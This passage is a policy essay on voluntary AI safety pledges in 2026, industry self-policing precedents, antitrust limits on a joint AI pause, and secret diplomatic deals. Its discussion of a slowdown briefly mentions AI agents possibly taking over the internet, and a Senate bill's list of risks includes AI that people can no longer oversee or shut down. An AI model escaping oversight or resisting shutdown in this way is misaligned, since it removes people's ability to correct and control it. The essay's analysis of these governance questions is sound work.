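The September text contained no dates. Trump's new AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December, after its officials had met the six signers, the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company should do:

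| By | Each company should |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and, if it can, have independent directors meet to check its compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, but the first steps they require are small. A company can meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. The directors' meeting is only an aim. The pledges remain voluntary, and LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown whether a company that missed a deadline would face any consequences. The events of June might still make companies reluctant to miss one.

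### The Dumfries House Principles

Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signers of another pledge, made in Britain in the same week. King Charles had invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts discussions on British–American relations, drafted the pledge's ten principles from the talks.

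The companies agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern fairness, prudence, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. It is also unclear to whom the companies made these commitments, because a charity wrote the text and the king does not make government policy. Microsoft signed these principles but not the White House accord, which would have required it to hire an auditor.

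### Whether an outsider could tell that a pledge was broken

| Pledge | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing promise, 2023 | Whether the institute reports a test | Whether the company had promised one |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Public reports, and marks on images and sound | How well the company protects its weights |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Whether a framework exists, and when it appeared | Whether the company would stop at its own limit |
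| Anthropic's pause promise, 2023–2026 | Changes to the published policy | Whether its tests were strict enough to trigger a pause |
| White House accord, 2026 | Whether a company names an auditor and publishes a roadmap | Whether the controls work, unless the auditor may publish |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Who signed | Almost everything else |

The parts of these pledges that outsiders can check are mostly inexpensive ones, such as publishing a framework or hiring an auditor, which cost a large developer a tiny fraction of what it spends on computing. Stopping a profitable model would cost far more, and the company usually decides for itself when its pledge requires that. The companies' good record of publishing documents is therefore a poor guide to whether they would keep a promise that became expensive.

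The companies had a reason for choosing vague terms besides leaving themselves a way out. In 2023 nobody knew how to measure many of the dangers, and an exact limit might soon have looked foolish. But this does not explain why the Bletchley promise had no signed text, or why the 2026 accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, since the companies and governments could have settled both points without knowing more about AI.

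## Competitors policing one another: nuclear operators, chemical makers, gene synthesis firms and AI companies

Under the September 2026 accord, each AI company hires its own auditor and appoints its own oversight committee, and none has to answer to its rivals. Companies in some other dangerous industries do answer to one another, usually because a disaster at one firm damaged all of them. How well this has worked depends largely on who inspects, who sees the findings and what happens to a company after a bad finding.

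### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Regulators shut down other reactors from the same manufacturer until their owners had made changes, and public support for nuclear power fell. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company operating an American power reactor joined.

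Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its own staff and engineers on loan from other operators. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings or the reports behind them, though staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, may read the reports. When a campaign group sued for other INPO reports that the commission held, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could keep them secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

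Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes a private annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives of all the companies how each plant had scored. An executive with a poor rating had to face the other executives, whose businesses could be ruined by an accident at his plant.

Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident's damage to the public exceeds the insurance on the plant that caused it, the owners of all the other plants must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

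At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, however, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president and chairman both left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the regulator behind it, which had the power to close a plant.

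American reactors became more reliable. Each averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. They generated 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at full power in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. But INPO's contribution is hard to measure, because every operator joined, leaving researchers no outsiders to compare with the members, and because the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. The system also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

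One objection to using INPO as a model for AI is that most of its members in the 1980s were regional monopolies, which could share their best methods without losing customers. But Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures, after about half of America's reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. So competition alone need not destroy such a system. Her finding may not apply to AI, though, because running a reactor badly doesn't improve the electricity and often puts the reactor out of service, while an AI company that skips safety tests may get a better product to market first.

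### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started three years earlier. All members had to adopt its principles and codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. But at first each company assessed its own compliance. No outsider checked the assessments, and the association did not expel members for poor results.

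Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether members became cleaner. They used the government's register of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and type of business, weighted by toxicity, and compared its actual emissions with that estimate. Firms that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

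This result does not prove that the programme made anyone worse, because the firms that joined may have had older plants that were harder to clean up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used statistical methods to correct for a firm's decision to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Emissions across the whole sample were falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of progress.

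The most likely reason that a promise to be cleaner made plants dirtier is that membership protected companies from criticism. A company could point to the programme when neighbours or officials complained, and it got the same protection whether or not it spent money on cleaner equipment. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumptions used to correct for self-selection. But two studies with different methods found no sign of the benefit the industry had promised.

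A companion study by the same two economists, published in the same year, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. The difference makes sense if companies respond to what others can see, since an explosion makes the news, stops production and reminds the public of Bhopal, while a slightly higher figure in an emissions register does not.

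In the 2000s, the association began requiring members to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems, and it started publishing measures of each company's performance. This answered the main criticism, but certification auditors check whether a company has procedures and follows them, not how much it pollutes. The pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they are evidence against self-assessment but can't be used to judge whether certification fixed its problems.

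### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and a few of these orders could help someone recreate a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to a common screening protocol. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, have an expert review any match and refuse orders they cannot clear. They also keep records for investigators.

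The consortium has said that its members represent about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. The remaining suppliers matter more than their share suggests, because a buyer whom one company refuses can try another. Screening also costs money and delays orders without benefiting honest customers, so a supplier that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster than the members that do. In the prisoner's dilemma, this advantage is the temptation payoff.

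Tests of the system have been discouraging. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers, including consortium members, had shipped them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Turning those pieces into a working virus would still take considerable skill, but the result shows that a company's promise to screen orders did not reliably predict what it would ship.

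A second case went better. Microsoft researchers and several partners found that screening software missed many dangerous sequences that AI tools had redesigned. They privately told the software's suppliers and government officials, helped to write a fix, and kept the flaw secret until the repair was done. They published in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after they had started. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to work. The suppliers competed with one another, but none gained anything by leaving the flaw unfixed.

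Governments have been slow to turn the voluntary rules into law. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new policy. His AI plan of July 2025 proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. At the start of 2026 no American law required suppliers to screen. The European Commission had proposed in December 2025 to make screening compulsory in the European Union.

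| | Who inspects | Who sees the result | What a poor result costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | The operator, its fellow chief executives and its insurer; the regulator may read reports | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possibly the regulator's attention |
| Responsible Care at first | Each company itself | The company and the association | Very little |
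| Responsible Care since the 2000s | Auditors whom the company hires | The company and the association; some results are public | Possible loss of certification and membership |
| Gene synthesis | Each company itself, with occasional tests by researchers | The public, if the researchers publish | Bad publicity |

INPO kept its findings from the public and still seems to have worked better than Responsible Care did in its early years, when it had neither publicity nor penalties. Publicity is therefore not essential if the people who see a bad result can penalize the company. Gene synthesis has the further problem that a supplier can stay out of the consortium, whereas every American reactor operator joined INPO.

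### What AI companies tell one another

The AI companies' nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum has organised information-sharing among its members about weaknesses and threats, but it does not inspect or rate the companies. Neither SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) nor any start-up is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

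Two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, also tested each other's models in a joint evaluation in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that they used only models already on the market, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract the attention of competition authorities. An INPO team, by contrast, sees a plant's problems before they become public.

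Companies have a common interest in preventing *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. American developers accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation through accounts that hide who is behind them. One developer may see only a few of the suspicious accounts, but the pattern becomes clear if several developers compare their records. Chris Meserole, the forum's director, told Congress that American models once had a lead of 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut it to four to six months. Yet he testified that competition law had made members very cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed stopping it at all.

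Companies may find the law a convenient excuse. Sharing records also reveals something about a developer's customers and defences, and Just Security accepts that rivalry between the companies plays a part. But Meserole was describing a threat on which the members' interests largely coincide. If legal advice stopped them from cooperating even on that threat, it probably has some effect on cooperation over harder questions too.

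The June dispute between Anthropic and the government over the gap in Fable 5's safeguards led to another joint project. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos, on a shared scale for rating such failures. Spencer Fane reports that they are modelling it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to score software flaws from 0 to 10, based partly on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm would follow.

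A shared scale would have given both sides in June something more precise to argue about. It would also make a red line such as "no release with a serious known flaw" easier to check. But the companies writing the scale sell the models it would rate, so they have an interest in making it lenient. Someone would also have to decide at what score a company must withdraw a model. The software scale has never included an equivalent rule, and each software company decides how quickly to fix its flaws.

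### The call for a slowdown

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four rival AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September 2026. At 10 a.m. in Washington, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers must pace their work and warning that AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote an hour later that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m.

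ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan. Developers would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices and company laptops. The leading companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Those governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint rules on testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still.

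The only definite promise that weekend concerned the evaluators. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Nobody said how much development should slow, who would measure the slowdown or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. The four executives had not made a bargain by Lipson's test, because none had said what he would give up in return for the others' restraint.

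They also spoke for only part of the industry. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, or projects linked to the Communist Party would overtake them. If Meserole's figure of four to six months is right, they have little room to slow down. Trump rejected the calls, and the accord he and six companies signed 17 days later contains no limit on speed.

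The companies also had a selfish reason to call for restraint. Berkowitz noted that members of Congress were pressing for action before the midterm elections, and that a public commitment to safety might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Nuclear operators acted from a similar motive in 1979. Fear of regulation can lead to real inspections, as it did at INPO, or to a program that shields companies from regulation, as Responsible Care did early on, so we can't predict the outcome from the motive alone.

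### How competition law treats a joint pause

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which lowers the value of a subscription, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

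The suit rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains someone's trade, courts have developed two ways to apply it:

- Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*. The court does not ask whether they did any good. Fixing prices and dividing up customers belong here, and so, usually, does an agreement to limit output.
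- Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*. They examine the market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Both tests require an agreement. A company that slows down by itself breaks no competition law, even if it expects others to follow. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that it isn't enough for plaintiffs to show that rivals behaved alike; they need facts that suggest the rivals agreed. The subscribers can point to four public statements on one day. The companies' best defence is the vagueness of the September call, which also makes it a weak restraint on them. They can reply that each executive merely gave his opinion and that nobody agreed on a pace.

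Even public statements can lead to antitrust action. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a call the terms on which his company would end a price war with its only rival. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. The company settled in 2006.

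A pause with real terms would be in much greater legal danger. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applied the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has found a remedy. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves:

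| Version of the pause | Why it would hold | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Reputation | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order a pause | The auditor's contracts | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | Mutual commitments and penalties | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
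| A law requires developers to stop | State enforcement | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead notes that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause more likely to last also prove to a court that the competitors made an agreement. Judges have learned to look for these features because cartels need them too, as the price-fixing formula given earlier implies.

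If the companies defended a pause by arguing that it saves lives, the closest precedent would be against them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself because it considered competition dangerous.

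The companies could find some defense in a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football. The Court repeated that limits on output are usually illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because teams can't offer a league without some common rules. It still ruled against the television plan. An AI company might argue by analogy that common safety tests expand the market because customers won't trust powerful models without them. That argument works fairly well for a shared testing standard but badly for an agreement to stop building models, which removes products from the market altogether.

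Even a company with a good legal case may not want to risk being sued. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of the federal government's position. Felstead expects cautious company lawyers to advise against a pause because of these risks.

### Ways to cooperate with less legal risk

A company can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which officials say whether they would challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The department normally publishes the request and its answer, so outsiders can learn what the companies want to do. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, recommends this procedure to keep companies defending themselves together against AI threats from becoming "a front for an illegal cartel".

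Such reviews can be quick, although Just Security objects that they often take months. In March 2020 both agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days, and the Justice Department soon cleared medical suppliers to work together on protective equipment. The other weakness is harder to fix, because a letter states only what federal officials intend to do and does not stop subscribers or states from suing.

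Another federal law, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, already provides stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors that gives them a defence against competition claims. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not serve the purpose. FEMA, the disaster agency, used this power during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. AI companies would need an administration willing to sponsor such an agreement.

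Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that officials had known of their programme and approved. The Supreme Court found that this gave them no immunity. So if the White House quietly asked several developers to hold back their next models, each could agree separately with the government, but a promise to one another would still be risky. Companies may safely join in asking Congress for a law that slows them all down, because the courts protect joint lobbying. The subscribers who sued in September said they did not object to such lobbying.

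The existing routes cover shared tests, incident reports and research much better than they cover a pause. Some lawyers think these routes are enough. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for instance, guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

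### Whom a safety pact might shut out

Critics of the AI companies fear that a safety agreement would protect the leaders from competition, and history gives them good reason to worry. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share their patents and research on reducing exhaust pollution. The Justice Department sued them in 1969 for using the arrangement to delay the new equipment, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model building code, and the plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had cited fire safety, but a jury found that they had broken competition law, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988.

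David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made this charge on 12 September. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, and wrote that otherwise people would know their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The administration later called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also doubted the companies' sincerity, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. From the other political side, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

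Nolan found that smaller companies and those that release open models worry about safety rules drawn up in private between the government and a few dominant firms. Customers might come to prefer closed models with unofficial government approval, even though nobody had banned the alternatives. A shared scale for safeguard failures could have a similar effect. Open models would probably score badly however careful their developers had been, because anyone can remove the safeguards.

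The companies' best reply is that a slowdown at the frontier would mostly restrain the leaders. Smaller firms with weaker models could keep working and catch up, which a company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to want. This argument is convincing if the limit applies only to highly capable models, but less so if the agreement also requires every developer to house a team of outside evaluators. A large company could easily afford that expense, but it might put a start-up out of business. A pause can also benefit four leading companies if it lets them all spend less on computing for a year without losing their positions.

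Sacks's challenge also has a partial answer. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to rivals that don't, so its refusal to go first does not prove bad faith. But it can do several useful things alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need an exemption before starting this sort of work, whereas Amodei wanted the government at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

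### A bill to exempt safety agreements

Congress has faced a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and the following year Congress passed a law that exempted such sharing. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they asked the public what should replace them.

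Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill for AI on 23 July 2026, with sponsors from both parties in the House. Earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes well beyond conversations. It would allow companies:

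- to share information and resources in good faith to deal with a listed AI risk;
- to agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce such a risk.

The listed risks include theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. Before a joint delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill does not require a waiting period or limit how long a delay may last.

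If someone sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith and their exclusive purpose. A Just Security article considers abuse highly unlikely under these conditions. The article discloses that its writers' organisation wrote an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so it is not a neutral source. The bill expressly excludes price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets from its protection for sharing information, but it does not repeat this exclusion for joint delays, where only the "exclusive purpose" test would prevent such conduct.

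That test may also be too strict to reassure the companies. A developer that postpones an expensive training run saves money, and a plaintiff could argue that saving money was a substantial part of the delay's purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is that China develops or deploys AI in a threatening way, so an administration opposed to a slowdown could argue that any American pause increases that risk.

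The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists in November for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled the long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought Congress might write rules into law that the technology would soon make obsolete. A third doubted that the developers would put safety first under any such arrangement and wanted regulation instead. The Chamber did not name the contributors or publish a count, so the report is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of specialist opinion.

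The bill would also keep the notices secret. The Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and could not release them under the freedom of information law. Rival developers could therefore lawfully agree not to release a model and tell only the Justice Department, leaving their customers, smaller competitors and the agencies that test AI unaware of the agreement.

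## What secrecy buys and what exposure costs: missiles, Israel's nuclear weapons and tapped communications

The bill before the Senate would let AI companies hide a joint delay from their customers. Governments have hidden much larger bargains from their allies, their legislatures and later presidents. Several are old enough that historians have read the files, which show who knew, whom they misled, what the secrecy made possible and what happened when it ended.

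### The missile trade of 1962

On 27 October 1962 Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The United States wanted Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba, and that morning Khrushchev had publicly demanded that it take its Jupiter missiles out of Turkey in return. President Kennedy asked his brother Robert, the attorney general, to talk to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy recorded that he phoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 p.m. and asked him to come to his office half an hour later.

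The Soviet Union publicly agreed to withdraw its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy also said privately that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, explains that an open trade would have looked to the American public and to NATO allies like a concession to blackmail. Secrecy let President Kennedy avoid that impression while giving up missiles he considered of little use.

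Khrushchev then tried to put the private half of the deal in writing. Robert Kennedy read the letter overnight and told Dobrynin it was misleading, according to his own account in a National Security Archive document (1962). In his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin reported that at the same meeting Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" on Turkey but would not exchange letters about it, however confidential. Kennedy feared such a letter might surface years later and ruin his political career. He gave the letter back, and Moscow accepted an oral promise.

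A list republished by Portside names nine American officials who knew of the deal, including the Kennedy brothers but not Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Within hours of the settlement, President Kennedy telephoned his predecessors Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover and deliberately misinformed them, according to History News Network. He told Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal". Early the next year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Congress that there had been no trade. Turkey and Italy, which also gave up its Jupiters, had to accept the explanation that submarines would do the job better. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the US Embassy that some Italians suspected the truth.

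The United States removed the last Jupiters from Turkey in April 1963, six months after promising to do so. The secret lasted about 26 years, though it weakened gradually. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein used newly declassified records to show that Kennedy had made at least a "hedged promise" to withdraw the missiles. The surviving participants did not fully acknowledge the deal until long afterward, in 1989, when Dobrynin described his meeting with Robert Kennedy.

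By then, exposure did almost no harm, because the missiles were long gone and most of the participants had retired. The concealment probably did more. For years, people who studied the crisis had good reason to think that firmness alone had made an opponent back down, and some of them went on to make foreign policy.

### Why Khrushchev kept quiet

The secrecy hurt Khrushchev. He seemed to have retreated in return for only a promise not to invade Cuba, and the Chinese government mocked him for it. He could have improved his reputation by revealing the deal over the missiles in Turkey, but he did not.

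In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson studied similar behaviour in military interventions. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American airmen heard Russian on the radio and their government knew who was flying, yet both the Truman and Eisenhower administrations kept quiet. Carson argues that both sides kept the secret because they wanted to limit the war. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, voters and members of Congress would have demanded a response, and Moscow would have found it harder to back down in public. Each government could also infer from the other's silence that it probably did not want a bigger clash.

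On this account, adversaries can keep a shared secret even when either could expose it, because exposure would create pressures that neither wants to face. The secrecy should break down when one side wants to escalate, or when a third party such as a journalist publishes the facts.

Carson's argument fits the Jupiter deal fairly well, but Khrushchev also had a simpler reason to keep quiet. Robert Kennedy's notes for his meeting with Dobrynin on 30 October include a warning that the deal was off if the Soviets published any document about it. Until April 1963, revealing the deal would have lost Khrushchev the missile withdrawal. The threat had less force after that, although the notes also include a warning that later publication would damage relations. Khrushchev's silence after April 1963 is therefore better evidence for Carson's argument. He was by then negotiating the test ban treaty with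 President Kennedy, who would have struggled to get it through the Senate if accused of trading away an ally's missiles.

The same logic could apply to AI. If the United States found that a Chinese model had broken into one of its power companies, it might complain over the new incident line and say nothing publicly, to avoid having to retaliate. That could prevent a crisis, but other power companies would not know to check their systems.

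### The understanding on Israel's nuclear weapons

In 1969 Israel was building nuclear weapons while its ally, the United States, was asking other countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise never to acquire such weapons. That spring and summer, Nixon administration officials debated whether to press Israel to stop, and even whether to delay delivery of Phantom jets it had already bought, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014). Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Israelis had "persistently deceived us" about the programme, JTA reported. He expected Israel to have ten missiles with nuclear warheads by the end of 1970.

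Nixon met Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. In *Israel crosses the threshold*, Cohen and Burr (2006) used declassified files to reconstruct what followed. State Department officials had warned before the visit that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", in which case it would have been too late to prevent one. Neither leader is known to have left a record of what they agreed. Cohen and Burr quote Meir as later saying of Nixon, "I could not quote him then, and I will not quote him now." The Washington Times (2009) also found that no single document describes the accord.

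Historians therefore infer the terms from what both governments did next. In February 1970 Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told Kissinger that in light of the September conversation Israel had "no intention to sign" the treaty. The White House then ended the secret annual visits by American officials to the Israeli reactor at Dimona. A National Security Archive summary records both steps. Israel neither announced its weapons nor openly tested one. Most likely, Washington agreed to stop pressing Israel as long as it kept its weapons hidden.

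It helped that Israel had long promised publicly not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. When a Pentagon official asked in 1968 what "introduce" meant, Rabin suggested that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor announced it. American officials had understood the word to cover mere possession. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could possess nuclear weapons without breaking its promise only if it kept them secret.

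The secrecy misled much of the American government. In May 1970, lower-level officials still thought the Dimona visits might resume. In 1975, the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced of it. Meanwhile, other countries were deciding whether to give up nuclear weapons and did not know that Washington had made an exception for Israel.

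Kissinger had argued in July 1969 that the United States should perhaps aim, at a minimum, to keep Israel's weapons from becoming an established international fact. An open announcement could have pushed Arab governments to seek their own weapons or a Soviet guarantee. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by Allison Carnegie and Carson, argues more generally that publicising a breach of a rule can weaken the rule, because other states learn how common breaches are and prepare to break it themselves. The argument is serious, but officials who have agreed to overlook a breach have a strong interest in accepting it.

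The arrangement survived exposure. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Israel kidnapped him and imprisoned him for 18 years, but it did not confirm that it had nuclear weapons, and American governments kept to their side of the arrangement. Arab diplomats have complained at treaty meetings about the double standard ever since. The arrangement apparently depended more on official silence than on others not knowing. A government can choose not to react to a suspicion or a newspaper report, but this is much harder after an official announcement.

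### An agreement on chip tools that nobody would announce

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese companies make some machines that no American company does, so the restrictions could fail without those two governments' cooperation. According to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), officials from the three countries concluded an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023 and did not plan to announce it.

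Unnamed people told Bloomberg about the deal the same day, and another confirmed it to the Associated Press that Sunday (Madhani, 2023). The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had already said he would tell the public about any agreement only in a "very limited way", according to Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions*. Several Japanese suppliers said they had heard nothing from their own authorities. ASML, the Dutch company with the most at stake, said only that governments had taken "steps" towards an agreement, eeNews Europe reported.

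Two months later the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own new export controls. Neither named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with the United States, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls on Semiconductor Equipment*. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September.

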